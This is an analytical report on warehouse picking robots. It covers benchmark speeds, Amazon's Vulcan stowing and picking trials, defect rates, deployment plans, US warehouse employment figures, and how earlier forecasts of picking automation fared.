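Amazon has published data with a far more realistic range of items. *ARMBench* (2023) covers more than 235,000 picks of over 190,000 different objects by a robot arm in an Amazon warehouse. It tests how well software can separate the items in a picture, identify them and spot defects. It doesn't measure grasping, since nobody can tell from recordings whether a new robot would have dropped the item, so it doesn't give forecasters a figure for picks per hour.

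*The ACRV Picking Benchmark (APB)* (2016) proposed a standard test using a shelf and objects that any laboratory could buy. Speeds reported since then are still hard to compare because they come from different robots, objects and rules.

### General-purpose robot models

Many robotics groups have since moved from purpose-built picking systems to general-purpose models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) call such models the default for robot manipulation.

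In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four robot-control models at moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. None could do the task without extra training, so each was trained on about 13 hours of human demonstrations before the test. The operator running the trials didn't know which model was controlling the robot. The best models took about 77 seconds per item, with an allowance for failures, while a person operating the same robot arm remotely took 10.5 seconds.

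A person using her own hands would presumably be faster still. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation of the benchmark a month before the paper, put the best model at 5 per cent of human throughput, compared with 14 per cent in the paper. The difference may be due to a faster human baseline in the presentation. The presentation also reported an average of about four minutes between calls for human help. At 77 seconds per item, that is about one call for every three items.

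Here too, the best model depended on the measure. One model was best at moving items within 30 seconds, another had the best speed relative to the human operator in Arkhangelskiy's average over the four objects, and a third beat the operator's time most often. Many published comparisons are also too small to rank models that perform similarly. In 13 robotics papers that Arkhangelskiy surveyed, the typical test had 10 to 20 trials, but reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points takes at least 600 trials.

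One of the four models, Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$, also appears in other tests, with very different results. In *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), it completed at least 95 of 100 pick-and-place trials. In Arkhangelskiy's test, it moved an item within 30 seconds only 47 per cent of the time. In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 simulated tasks with time limits, such as pressing an emergency stop soon after a warning appears. It did best of more than 30 methods, yet succeeded on time in only 8.3 per cent of attempts when the clock kept running while it computed. People controlling the simulated robot remotely succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The three groups used different tasks and trained the model separately, so none of these scores measures its general ability.

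Other researchers control robots with general AI models that were not specially trained for it. The approach is several years old, but its results improved sharply in 2026. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Astra's scores range from 22 per cent, when it controlled the arm directly, to 85 per cent, when it had software tools and about a page of guidance for each task. Another system's RoboDojo score fell from 47 per cent to 1 per cent when a recount applied the benchmark's own limit on the number of steps. Speed is a severe problem outside simulation. On a real arm, leading AI models took about 30 minutes over tasks that a person does in 20 seconds.

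### Whether the scores would have given a date

The table lists picking speeds in units per hour, meaning items handled successfully in an hour. Some of these speeds are calculated from the reported counts and times.

| Year | Robot | What it picked | Units per hour | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Berlin team | Particular items from a shelf, 25 known products | 30 | 400 |
| 2016 | Team Delft | Particular items from a fuller shelf, 39 known products | 37 | none |
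| 2017 | Cartman, day-long test | 17 items, moved back and forth between containers | 86 | 400 |
| 2019 | Dex-Net 4.0 | Any object from a heap | over 300 | none |
| 2019 | Self-taught laboratory robot | Any ten objects from a bin of twenty | 425 | 600 |
| 2026 | *Pickalo* | Two types of industrial part | 578 and 616 | none |
| 2026 | Best models tested by Arkhangelskiy | Four types of household object | about 46 | about 340, by remote control |

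The 2026 models in the last row are slower than Cartman was in 2017, but they learned the job from demonstrations, without engineers writing rules for each kind of grip. They belong to a different line of development, so a trend that combined them with the other rows would be meaningless.

A forecaster in 2017 could have avoided some of this by using only the contest and its robots. Suppose she assumed that speed would keep growing by a constant percentage each year. Going from 30 units per hour in 2015 to Cartman's advertised 120 in 2017 means doubling every year, so robots would reach 400 in 2019. If she used the 86 per hour that Cartman completed in its long test, they would reach 400 in 2020. If she used its speed in the final, where it moved 23 items in 27 minutes, or 51 an hour, they would reach 400 in 2025. Team Delft had averaged 55 an hour over its two events the year before, so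 if she compared Cartman's final with that, she would find no growth to project.

The 2019 forecast would have looked correct, because a laboratory robot passed 400 that year. But that robot was allowed to pick any object in the bin, while a warehouse has to send the specific item a customer ordered.

Picks per hour also leave out damage. The 2015 contest deducted only 5 points for damage, while a correct pick earned at least 10, so a robot could break an item and still gain points overall, even though a customer would not consider that a success.

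Comparisons are more useful when the conditions stay fixed. With the same controls on RoboDojo, a model from the generation before GPT-6 Astra scored less than 1 per cent and Astra scored 22 per cent. Forecasters should take such rapid progress seriously, but these benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Trained models reached 98.5 per cent on LIBERO, an older simulated test, so researchers made a harder version, on which models that had exceeded 90 per cent dropped to around 50. Within weeks of Astra's release, a system built on it scored 94 per cent on the new version. Both tests soon had little room left to measure further progress, and neither measured how many items an hour a robot could pick.

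### Where the best systems stand in late 2026

Purpose-built robots can now pick a few known types of part at roughly human speed. Mixed goods are harder, but Rivière and Denain rate the picking of items of varying weight and fragility as already in commercial use, citing Amazon's robots among others. They estimate that reliability is above 99 per cent in warehouses handling such goods. That estimate comes from interviews with roboticists, which are weaker evidence than a count of picks and failures would be.

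Most other handling work is further behind. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but can partly make up for this by working longer hours. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot sorted parcels for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95 per cent, at about a quarter of a worker's speed.

General-purpose models are good at simple picking without time pressure, but much worse at handling soft materials. The model in *ZERITH V2.5*, from November 2026, succeeded in at least 95 of 100 pick-and-place trials but fitted a liner into a bin in only 8 of 20. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) checked 324 models against 149 requirements for industrial use, such as safety and fast response, and found that even the best met only a fraction of them.

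Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle, ahead of speed, is getting robots to cope with objects and places they weren't trained on. Warehouses can partly avoid this problem because they are stable and their owners can design them around the robot. Picking robots can therefore be worth buying before robots in general can handle any object they are given.

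## Amazon's picking and stowing robots at work

Amazon owns its robots and the warehouses they work in, so it can choose which items to give a robot and send the rest to people. Its engineers have published detailed results for two robots that do the handling Kiva's machines left to people. In March 2025, one of the robots was nearly as fast as the people working on the same floor, but Amazon does not expect to use it widely until 2027.

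### An item's path through the warehouse

When a new item reaches a warehouse, a worker at a stowing station puts it into a fabric pod, a tall rack of cloth compartments with elastic bands across the front to hold items in. A mobile robot carries the pod into storage. Once a customer orders the item, a mobile robot brings the pod to a picking station, where another worker finds the item and puts it in a plastic tote, which then goes to packing. A warehouse might have 250 stowing stations and 100 picking stations, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*.

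Machines also do much of the work after packing. BTW Media lists Robin, an arm that moves packages from a pile onto mobile robots; Cardinal, an arm that sorts heavier parcels; and Proteus, a wheeled robot that moves carts.

Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and kept improving the part of the job Kiva had already automated, while people still took the items off the shelves. The later Hercules robot lifts about 567 kilograms, stands about 20 centimetres high instead of 30 and has half as many parts, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) describes Amazon's redesign of the software that decides which unit to pick from which pod.

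Pickers' work did change, though. Walking between shelves used to give them a short break after each item. Now the next pod comes to them, and Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026) notes that a worker may repeat the same movement without pause. Brad Greenwood, a business professor quoted in Wilkins's *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News* (2026), says the robots can "dictate the pace of work". This matters for a forecast because a picking robot must match human speed, which depends partly on the machines people work with.

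### Splitting up a two-handed job

Workers need a stepladder to reach the top of a pod. Amazon developed two robots, Vulcan Stow and Vulcan Pick, partly so that workers wouldn't have to climb. Both use sensors that measure how hard the robot is pushing, because it is almost impossible to put something into a packed compartment without touching what is already there.

Hudson and colleagues built the stowing robot. They note that a person uses one hand to hold back the elastic bands and move the contents, and the other to slide in the new item, often rubbing it against the items next to it. The team gave each part of the job its own device instead of building a pair of robot hands.

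A worker puts items on a conveyor, and a machine stores them in a wall of 32 slots. Once the software has matched an item to a compartment, the machine retrieves it and a small arm with a foam disc turns it to the correct angle. The item then rolls into a gripper made of two paddles with conveyor belts on their inner faces. A separate machine hooks the compartment's elastic bands out of the way. The gripper extends a thin aluminium plank, pushes the contents of the compartment aside, and runs its belts to feed the item into the gap.

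The robot therefore never has to pick an item out of a pile. The plank also keeps the new item away from the old ones, which prevents much of the damage from rubbing and catching. People are still faster at rearranging a compartment, but the robot makes up some of the time by opening the bands while it collects the item.

The stowing robot also has more choice than the robots in Amazon's contests had when picking. Its software has 32 items to match with up to 52 compartments, so it can start with the easy combinations. Like Kiva with its floor stickers, Amazon redesigned the task so that the robot did not need a human skill, in this case working with two hands.

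### Nearly as fast as a person

The team designed the robot to stow 80 per cent of the items in a warehouse at 300 an hour. In March 2025 it averaged 224 an hour, while people on the same floor averaged 243. Each robot could stow well over twice as much in its planned twenty-hour day as a person could in one shift.

In a separate test, a robot using the same planning method averaged 308 items an hour, and 326 with a newer method trained on past attempts. The rate of 224 may have been lower because of stoppages or fuller pods. A forecaster who had only the test result would have concluded that robots were already faster than people.

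Human observers also checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts. In a harmless failure, the robot kept hold of the item and could return it to the wall for another try. A defect was anything that needed correcting, such as an item on the floor.

| What the robot did | Attempts | Succeeded | Failed harmlessly | Caused a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the item into free space | about 80,000 | 90.72% | 5.68% | 3.60% |
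| Pushed other items aside first | about 20,000 | 66.67% | 23.66% | 9.68% |
| All attempts | 100,000 | 85.86% | 9.31% | 4.83% |

The average depends heavily on how full the pods are. If Amazon packed them more tightly, the robot would have to push items aside more often, and its success rate would fall even though the robot was no worse.

### Why equal speed was not enough

Harmless failures take up the robot's time, which the rate of 224 an hour already accounts for. Defects also take up people's time, which a count of items stowed leaves out. Of the 4,830 defects, 3,767 were items that fell to the floor and 244 were damaged goods. Most of the rest were problems such as items sticking out of a compartment, which could cause trouble when the pod moved.

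One worker feeds three robots, which each stow 224 items an hour, or 672 in total. A person stowing by hand manages 243, so the robots appear to cut human time per item by 64 per cent. But at the defect rate in the table, three robots cause about 38 defects an hour. If a person needed one minute to deal with each defect, the saving would drop to 41 per cent. At two minutes it would be 18 per cent, and at just under three minutes the robots would save no labour.

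These repair times are assumptions. People drop things too, so a full comparison would also count the time spent fixing their mistakes. Still, the calculation shows that making the robots faster would not help much, because they would also drop more items per hour and the repair time per item would stay the same.

Judged by speed alone, dropping an item can even look efficient. When the robot was putting items into free space, a harmless failure took 18.2 seconds on average, because it had to put the item back. An attempt that caused a defect took only 10.2 seconds. The newer planning method chooses the item and compartment that give the highest expected number of items per hour,

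$$p\,\frac{N+1}{T+t_1}+(1-p)\,\frac{N}{T+t_0}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $N$ is the number of items stowed so far, $T$ is the time spent so far, and $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the expected times for a successful and a failed attempt. In this formula a failure costs only time. It makes no difference whether the item stays safely in the gripper or breaks on the floor.

The elastic bands caused a similar problem. The hook failed to clear them completely in 4.8 per cent of stows. The robot still tried to stow the item, because 60 per cent of these attempts succeeded and trying took only one to four more seconds. But a loose band can fling the item back out, and incomplete clearing caused 19 per cent of the drops. The team decided this had to change before Amazon used more of the robots, and began developing software to predict when the robot should give up.

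Damage is rarer but more serious. Hudson and colleagues say that a stowing system is commercially viable only if damage is very rare. Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage. Another 14 per cent involved books whose pages caught and folded back during stowing, and 10 per cent involved light boxes crushed by a gripper that squeezed every item equally hard. Adjusting the grip to the item's weight should prevent the crushing. Bent pages are harder to prevent, since even a slight overlap with a neighbouring item can cause them.

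Amazon plans for the robots to do most of the work on the highest and lowest shelves, while people handle the middle ones and the difficult cases, such as bottles of liquid and tightly packed compartments. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people would stow 4.5 per cent faster. The work left for people can get quicker because they no longer need a ladder, but it can also get slower because they handle more of the awkward items.

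### Picking the item a customer ordered

A picking robot has less choice, because it has to find the ordered item wherever it is. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes how Amazon's robot does this. One arm hooks back the elastic bands. A second reaches in with a camera and a suction cup and pulls the item out onto a conveyor that rises to meet it.

When a robot pulls an item sideways off a shelf, friction can drag a neighbouring item out too. Robots that lift items out of an open box mostly avoid this problem because gravity tends to keep the other items in the box. The shelf-picking robot monitors the items by camera during the pick, so it can change its movement if things shift. This raised the success rate from 86 to 91 per cent.

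Amazon ran the robot in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025, for about six hours each weekday. Before sending the robot a request, software used existing photographs of the pod to check that it could identify the item, that nothing was in the way, that there was room to move the item out, and that a suction cup could grip it. If any check failed, the request went to a person.

From January to March 2025, the robot station received 6,561 requests that had passed this check. It sent 1,270 of them, or 19.4 per cent, to people because it could not find a safe way to open the bands or take the item. Another 134 failed because of system faults or trouble with the bands. The robot attempted the remaining 5,157 and succeeded 4,690 times.

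That is 90.9 per cent of attempts but only 71.5 per cent of the requests it received. The share of all customer requests is lower still, because the check had already removed the hard ones. Park and colleagues designed the system to take up to 80 per cent of requests. If it took that many and performed as it did in the trial, 1,000 requests would turn out like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
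| Software sends the request straight to a person | 200 |
| Robot finds no safe plan | 155 |
| System or elastic bands fail | 16 |
| Robot tries and fails | 57 |
| Robot succeeds | 572 |

People would still pick 428 of the 1,000 items, even though the robot fails in only 9 per cent of its attempts. A forecaster who used 9 per cent as the exception rate would greatly overestimate the number of jobs this robot could replace.

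How much work an exception causes depends on when the system finds the problem. If the software rejects a request in advance, the pod goes straight to a person and the pick may take no longer than usual. If the robot finds no plan, it has to release the pod, and a mobile robot takes the pod to a person. Park and colleagues worry that these extra trips will cause congestion. Exceptions cause the most work when the robot drops or damages an item or takes the wrong one, because someone has to fix the mistake as well as complete the order.

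Most failures were minor. In about two thirds of failed attempts, the robot left the item in its compartment, and in about a quarter it pulled out more than one item. Drops outside the conveyor, wrong items and damage were much rarer, though the robot sometimes confused products in nearly identical packaging, such as black and white earbuds.

The check on the photographs made more difference than any improvement in grasping. The robot found no plan for more than 60 per cent of requests without it, and for 19 per cent with it. The check prevented wasted trips, but it did not reduce the number of hard items that people had to pick. Such progress makes a robot more worthwhile to run but no better at handling items, so a grasping benchmark would not show it.

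### Easier jobs for robot arms

Robin had reached a much larger scale years earlier. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) report in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that by 2023 it was handling up to 6 million packages a day and had handled over 2 billion in total. It takes packages from a pile one at a time, so it can start with whichever looks easiest to grip. Amazon's engineers first wrote rules for choosing a package, such as taking the largest or the highest. They later trained a model on past picks to predict which attempt was most likely to succeed.

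Huxiu reports that in a test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the model succeeded 93.73 per cent of the time, compared with 92.28 per cent for the best of the older methods. This gain of 1.45 percentage points cut failures by nearly a fifth, from 89,378 to 72,789. If people had to deal with every failure, this work would fall by the same proportion.

Some failed picks are easier to recover from than others, which helps explain why Amazon can use Robin so widely with a success rate not far above Vulcan Pick's. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), about another Amazon picking system, explains that the robot can try again if the item stays undamaged in its container. If the item falls, a person may have to remove it, and if the robot lifts two items at once, it causes errors further down the line. In a one-week test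 of about 17,000 attempts, a new way of choosing picks showed the potential to reduce drops by 41 per cent but double picks by only 2 per cent, a difference that a single success rate would not show.

Sparrow, a robot arm Amazon introduced in 2022, can handle individual products. Amazon uses it in Sequoia, a storage system that keeps stock in totes instead of fabric pods. When Sequoia opened in Houston in 2023, machines brought the totes to a worker at a comfortable height, but the worker still took out the products customers had ordered. Sparrow then combined the leftover stock so that full totes went back into storage.

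Totes could also make that job easier for robots to take over. atomsfrontier (2026) argues in *The Box Does Half the Picking* that a camera and a suction cup are enough for an open plastic tote, whereas a fabric pod took years of work on force sensing. The newsletter probably understates the difficulty, since robots still lift two items at once from totes. But Park and colleagues also say that suction tools widely solve the problem of lifting items from open containers. Amazon can therefore reduce its need for better robots by replacing its shelves, although this costs money and older warehouses are full of fabric pods.

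Amazon estimates that its newest warehouses, which combine several of these systems, will be 25 per cent more productive. If productivity here means output per hour of human work, each package will need 20 per cent less labour. The estimate covers all the systems together, so we cannot tell from it how much of the saving would come from picking.

### Blue Jay

In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a machine that used several arms to pick, stow and consolidate items in one place, replacing three separate robot stations. Greenawalt wrote for the company in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (2025) that Blue Jay could already handle about 75 per cent of the types of item Amazon stores. The machine was being tested at a site in South Carolina, and Amazon expected it to become a core part of its same-day delivery warehouses. Engineers had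 taken it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier robots.

On 25 February 2026, Amazon added a note to the announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay but would keep using the underlying technology. According to The Robot Report, Amazon moved the resources to other warehouse projects. Amazon has published nothing that explains why it stopped using the machine. Blue Jay may have been too expensive or too unreliable, or another project may have looked better.

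Amazon kept Vulcan, which it says can also handle about 75 per cent of items. The share of items a robot can handle is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will keep using it. A forecaster who took the October announcement as proof that robots could now do three warehouse jobs would have had to withdraw the forecast four months later.

### A million robots and a few thousand arms

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in June 2025, and most of its robots carry things. Scott Dresser, the vice-president in charge of Amazon's robotics, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that the company had thousands of arms that could handle products or packages, Huxiu reports. The total of a million therefore mostly reflects the automation of walking and carrying, which Kiva's robots could already replace in 2006, rather than picking.

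Amazon said on its second-quarter results call that it would more than double its number of robot arms during 2026, from this low base. But the total includes arms like Robin that only move packages, so it could double without any change in how many people pick and stow.

Even for Vulcan, the number of arms is a poor measure of how much work robots have taken over. The trial used a single Vulcan Pick station, which had five arms from February 2025 and took up the same space as a manual station. A thousand arms would equip 200 such stations, or all the picking stations in two warehouses of the size Amazon Science describes. Other versions have different numbers of arms, and *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* describes a system with ten.

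Amazon first piloted six stowing robots in Spokane, Washington, and planned to add 30 more there before a larger deployment in Germany. If each robot replaced one stowing station, all 36 would cover about a seventh of the stations in a warehouse with 250.

In May 2025, Fortune reported that further deployments of Vulcan in the United States and Germany would follow in 2026, and then a worldwide rollout (Hogg, 2025). As of October 2026, Vulcan had been working in Spokane and Hamburg since 2025, and Amazon expected to expand its use in 2027, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). This looks like a delay of about a year, although the two reports may refer to different stages of the plan.

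If the expansion happens in 2027, it will come about two years after the stowing robot worked at 92 per cent of human speed. Amazon didn't have to find a supplier or persuade a customer during that time, and it had the robots' full records. A warehouse company that had to buy its robots would probably take longer.

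## Warehouse jobs and the forecasts made about them

US warehouses had about 1,839,200 jobs in October 2026, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. That is more than two and a half times as many as in 2012, the year Amazon bought Kiva. Over that period, journalists and robot makers warned more than once that machines would soon do the picking.

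The table compares the number of jobs in the industry, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing*, with Amazon's reported worldwide headcount at the end of each year.

| Year | US warehouse jobs | Amazon employees worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 695,400 | 88,400 |
| 2015 | 842,600 | 230,800 |
| 2017 | 1,037,700 | 566,000 |
| 2019 | 1,238,700 | 798,000 |
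| 2020 | 1,418,000 | 1,298,000 |
| 2021 | 1,705,500 | 1,608,000 |
| 2022 | 1,915,300 | 1,541,000 |
| 2023 | 1,845,400 | 1,525,000 |
| 2024 | 1,861,800 | 1,556,000 |

Amazon's employee total includes its programmers and, from 2017, the shop staff of the grocery chain Whole Foods, but not the drivers who work for its delivery contractors. Its annual report for 2025 again lists more than 1.5 million employees.

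Only some warehouse workers pick items for orders. In 2025 the industry had 457,740 stock clerks and order fillers, about a quarter of its workforce. Another 433,060 people moved goods by hand, and 286,750 drove forklifts and similar vehicles. Even if robots took over everything the stock clerks and order fillers do, about three quarters of the jobs would remain.

### Online shopping, the pandemic and robots

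Government statisticians assign a job to an industry according to what people do at that site. A job at an Amazon fulfilment centre therefore counts as warehousing, even though Amazon is a retailer, as Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) explains. Online shopping moves work between industries. Customers in a bookshop take a book from the shelf and carry it to the till themselves, but when they order online, a warehouse pays someone to pick it. Part of the growth in warehouse jobs since 2012 is work that shop staff and customers used to do.

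The pandemic then sped this up. FreightWaves' *Monthly trucking employment report* put warehouse jobs at 1,342,000 in March 2020. Two years later they reached a record of 1,939,300, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, and then fell for more than a year. FreightWaves had reported a peak of 1,960,300 in June 2022, but the statisticians later revised the data. Because revisions can be this large, a change of a few thousand jobs in one month is weak evidence.

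Robots might have caused the fall after 2022, but then output per hour should have risen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Sectoral Output for Transportation and Warehousing* and Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing* make it possible to check:

| Period | Jobs | Output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2019 | +78% | +35% | −23% |
| 2019 to 2022 | +55% | +10% | −27% |
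| 2022 to 2024 | −3% | −8% | −7% |

Between 2022 and 2024, output fell faster than jobs. Warehouses probably cut staff because they had hired too many people during the pandemic and then had less work for them.

The earlier rows are stranger, because output per hour fell by almost half between 2012 and 2024, while Amazon was installing hundreds of thousands of robots. Taken literally, this means that human minutes per unit nearly doubled, which can't be true of picking itself, since a worker in a Kiva warehouse handles at least twice as much as one who walks the aisles. The most likely explanation is that the work changed. Moving a pallet of toothbrushes to a shop takes a few minutes, but sending the same toothbrushes to several hundred homes takes many hours. It is also hard to value the output of a warehouse that serves its own company and doesn't bill for its work. These figures therefore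 can't show whether robots saved labour on any particular task, only that any savings were too small to stop the industry's total hours from growing.

To estimate how many warehouse jobs robots have prevented, a forecaster has to estimate how many there would have been without robots, and that number depends heavily on which years of growth she projects forward. From 2012 to 2019, warehouses added about 78,000 jobs a year. If they had continued at that rate, they would have had about 1,782,000 in 2026, fewer than they actually have. But from 2017 to 2019 they added about 100,000 a year, and at that rate they would now have about 1,942,000, some 100,000 more than they actually have. Weak demand could explain that gap as well as robots could.

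The most recent figures are inconclusive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage* shows 55,000 fewer warehouse jobs in January 2026 than a year earlier, but little change from July to October. The average working week lengthened from 39.7 hours in June to 41.8 in September, so employers apparently weren't cutting hours instead of jobs. The productivity data end in 2024, before Amazon's stowing robot came close to human speed.

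### Forecasts that robots would soon do the picking

In a July 2017 Fortune article, *Robots Are Moving in on E-commerce Packing*, Morris (2017) warned that nearly a million American warehouse workers "may soon be under threat". The article drew on a Wall Street Journal report in which experts said picking robots were at least a year from full commercial use. A consultant estimated that the robots could cut the labour cost of filling online orders by a fifth.

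The warning has been wrong for nine years, as the industry now has about 800,000 more jobs than in 2017. "At least a year away" was a safe prediction, because only a success within a year could have disproved it. The consultant's estimate is more useful, and it doesn't support the warning. In a manual warehouse, picking accounts for about half the labour cost of online orders, according to Automated Warehouse's *6 factors shape the future of robotic picking, says Interact Analysis*. If so, saving a fifth of the total labour cost would leave 60 per cent of the picking cost.

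The next predictions came during the pandemic. *A new generation of AI-powered robots is taking over warehouses* (2021), in MIT Technology Review, predicted that within a few years machines could partly or fully do any task that had required hands. Rian Whitton, an analyst at ABI Research, estimated that warehouses were using about 2,000 AI-powered robots and would have tens of thousands within a few years. Derik Pridmore, who ran the robot software company Osaro, thought fully automated fashion warehouses could open within two years.

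Whitton was probably too optimistic. The market research firm Interact Analysis estimated that suppliers shipped fewer than 2,000 picking robots worldwide in 2022 and just over 3,000 in 2024, though the 2024 figure excludes sales to Amazon. At that rate the total would have been around 10,000 by the end of 2024. Pridmore said only that such warehouses "could" open, so a single one would have proved him right. But his statement was far off as a description of where the industry was heading, because Interact Analysis still considered picking single items difficult to automate after 2024. Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute gave a better forecast in the same article, pointing out that there are millions of warehouses and that nobody could refit them all overnight.

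Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, gave a clearer date. The Taipei Times reported that he told a conference in June 2019 that he expected grasping to be "a solved problem" within ten years. He said it had been incredibly difficult, probably because machine vision had to come first. The newspaper took him to mean that commercial robots would grasp items as reliably as people do.

Bezos's forecast runs until June 2029. In early 2025, Amazon's picking robot still failed in 9 per cent of attempts, even though software had sent the hardest items to people. Robots would have to improve greatly by the deadline to match human reliability across everything Amazon sells. They look much more likely to match it on most ordinary goods, which Bezos could reasonably call a solution. He predicted only the capability, and the newspaper added that such robots could lead to the automation of warehouse work around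 the world.

Amazon had been more cautious the month before, when Scott Anderson, then its head of warehouse robotics, told reporters that machines were at least ten years from processing a whole order without people. This has held up so far, although "at least" makes it another forecast that only an early success could disprove. Bezos and Anderson could both be right, because robots might grasp well by 2029 and still leave people to deal with damaged stock, missing labels and badly packed trucks. A forecaster who relied only on Bezos's prediction would have put the date of full automation too early.

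### The robot forecast that Interact Analysis cut

In about 2023, Interact Analysis predicted that warehouses would have just over 150,000 picking robots by 2030, with annual shipments rising from under 2,000 in 2022 to just above 50,000. IEN Europe's *According to Interact Analysis, 150k Picking Robots will be Installed by 2030* quotes the firm as saying that the installed robots would equal only 2 per cent of the number of people doing the relevant work.

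The firm called that work static manipulation, meaning handling goods while standing in one place. It expected the equivalent of 7.5 million full-time workers to be doing it worldwide by 2030, more than twice as many as in 2022, because more warehouses would work as Kiva's did, with people standing at stations instead of walking the aisles. The firm also predicted a boom in picking robots, but a much smaller one than in human picking.

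Robots equal in number to 2 per cent of the workers would not necessarily replace 2 per cent of them. If each robot worked two shifts a day at human speed, 150,000 robots could do the work of 300,000 people, or 4 per cent of the workforce. Some people would still be needed to supervise the robots, which would offset part of the labour saved. Interact Analysis assumed one full-time supervisor for every three to five robots at first, and one for every seven to ten by 2030.

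The firm later cut its forecast to nearly 27,000 shipments in 2030, excluding Amazon. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year from just over 3,000 in 2024, suppliers will sell about 78,000 robots between 2025 and 2030. Including those already in use, the total would be perhaps 90,000, compared with the 150,000 originally forecast. The comparison is rough, because the earlier forecast may have included Amazon's robots. But shipments in 2024 were already below the roughly 4,500 that steady growth towards the old target would have required.

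One cause of the shortfall is that the price of picking robots stayed level in 2023 and 2024, despite new low-cost competitors from China. Interact Analysis had expected the price to fall by 40 per cent by 2030 while warehouse labour became about 30 per cent more expensive. Relative to labour, robots would then have cost less than half as much as before.

Most of the other reasons have little to do with grasping either. High interest rates and fewer new warehouses reduced demand. Customers also worried that their supplier might go bankrupt or disappear into a larger company, as Kiva had, and Amazon's partial takeover of the robotics firm Covariant added to that worry. They became less interested in renting robots, which had spared them a large upfront payment. In warehouses that run only one shift, a robot could easily be too expensive to justify.

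The firm did name one technical obstacle. Single items are harder for robots to handle than whole cases, so robots that pick single items were spreading more slowly than robots that move cases. Machine vision and grippers had still improved significantly. A forecaster who followed only those improvements would have raised her estimate in the same years that Interact Analysis lowered its own.

### Amazon's plans to hire fewer people

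In October 2025, The New York Times described internal documents about Amazon's automation plans. Amazon's robotics team expected that by 2027 the company could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States. This would save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picked, packed and delivered. Executives had also told the board that they hoped to keep the American workforce from growing while selling twice as many products by 2033, which would reduce the number of people Amazon needed to hire by more than 600,000.

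Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. A spokeswoman said they reflected the views of one group within the company, and pointed out that Amazon was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season. Seasonal hiring doesn't contradict the plan, though, because a company can hire many people every autumn without its permanent workforce growing.

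Selling twice as much with the same number of people means halving the human time per product. According to the documents, Amazon had a way to do this with robots. Its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, employed a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have without them, and Amazon expected the difference to grow to about half in 2026. But the company's public figure was still lower in October 2026, when *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) put the productivity gain at Amazon's newer, more automated warehouses at about 25 per cent, which would reduce labour per package by only a fifth.

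Very few of these job losses would show up as layoffs, because warehouse workers leave so often. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon had been losing about 150 per cent of its hourly workers a year before the pandemic. At that rate, a warehouse with 1,000 posts has to hire 1,500 people a year to stay the same size. If robots make 200 posts unnecessary, the warehouse can hire 1,300 people instead, without laying anyone off.

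Like the bookseller that tripled its shipments, Amazon could carry out the whole plan to 2033 without any displacement. Outsiders would have to look for sales growing faster than staff, and there is already some sign of this. Amazon's annual reports show North American sales rising from $280 billion in 2021 to $387 billion in 2024, while its worldwide workforce shrank by about 3 per cent. But prices rose during those years, the sales figure includes advertising, and Amazon had more staff than it needed in 2021. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference came from robots, so the forecast of 160,000 will be very hard to score when 2027 is over.

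### Studies of workers and firms

A company that uses robots may also take business from one that doesn't, which may then cut jobs. Lynn Wu, a professor at the Wharton business school, co-wrote a study comparing Canadian firms that adopted robots with others in their industry. The early adopters became more competitive, grew and hired more people. "Any job loss comes from companies who did not adopt robots", she told MIT Technology Review.

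The study covers firms in general, so it is only indirect evidence about warehouses, and firms that buy robots may have grown faster even without them. It is still a good reason not to judge the effect of Amazon's robots by Amazon's own payroll. Shops that lost customers to Amazon may have cut staff, and those losses would appear in the retail statistics. Wu also expected the mix of jobs to change, with robots taking over middle-skilled work and leaving more jobs at the top and bottom of the skill range.

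The evidence on injuries is more direct. *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises an *ILR Review* study that compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones. Severe injuries were 40 per cent lower in the robotic warehouses, but minor injuries, linked to the strain of repeated movements, were 77 per cent higher. The researchers also read Reddit posts by Amazon workers, who described the robotic sites as easier on the body but more mentally exhausting, because the work was faster and more repetitive.

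Some of the difference in severe injuries may come from the goods, since Kiva's robots suit small items and the traditional warehouses probably handle more heavy ones. The rise in minor injuries is harder to explain that way, and it fits what the workers wrote.

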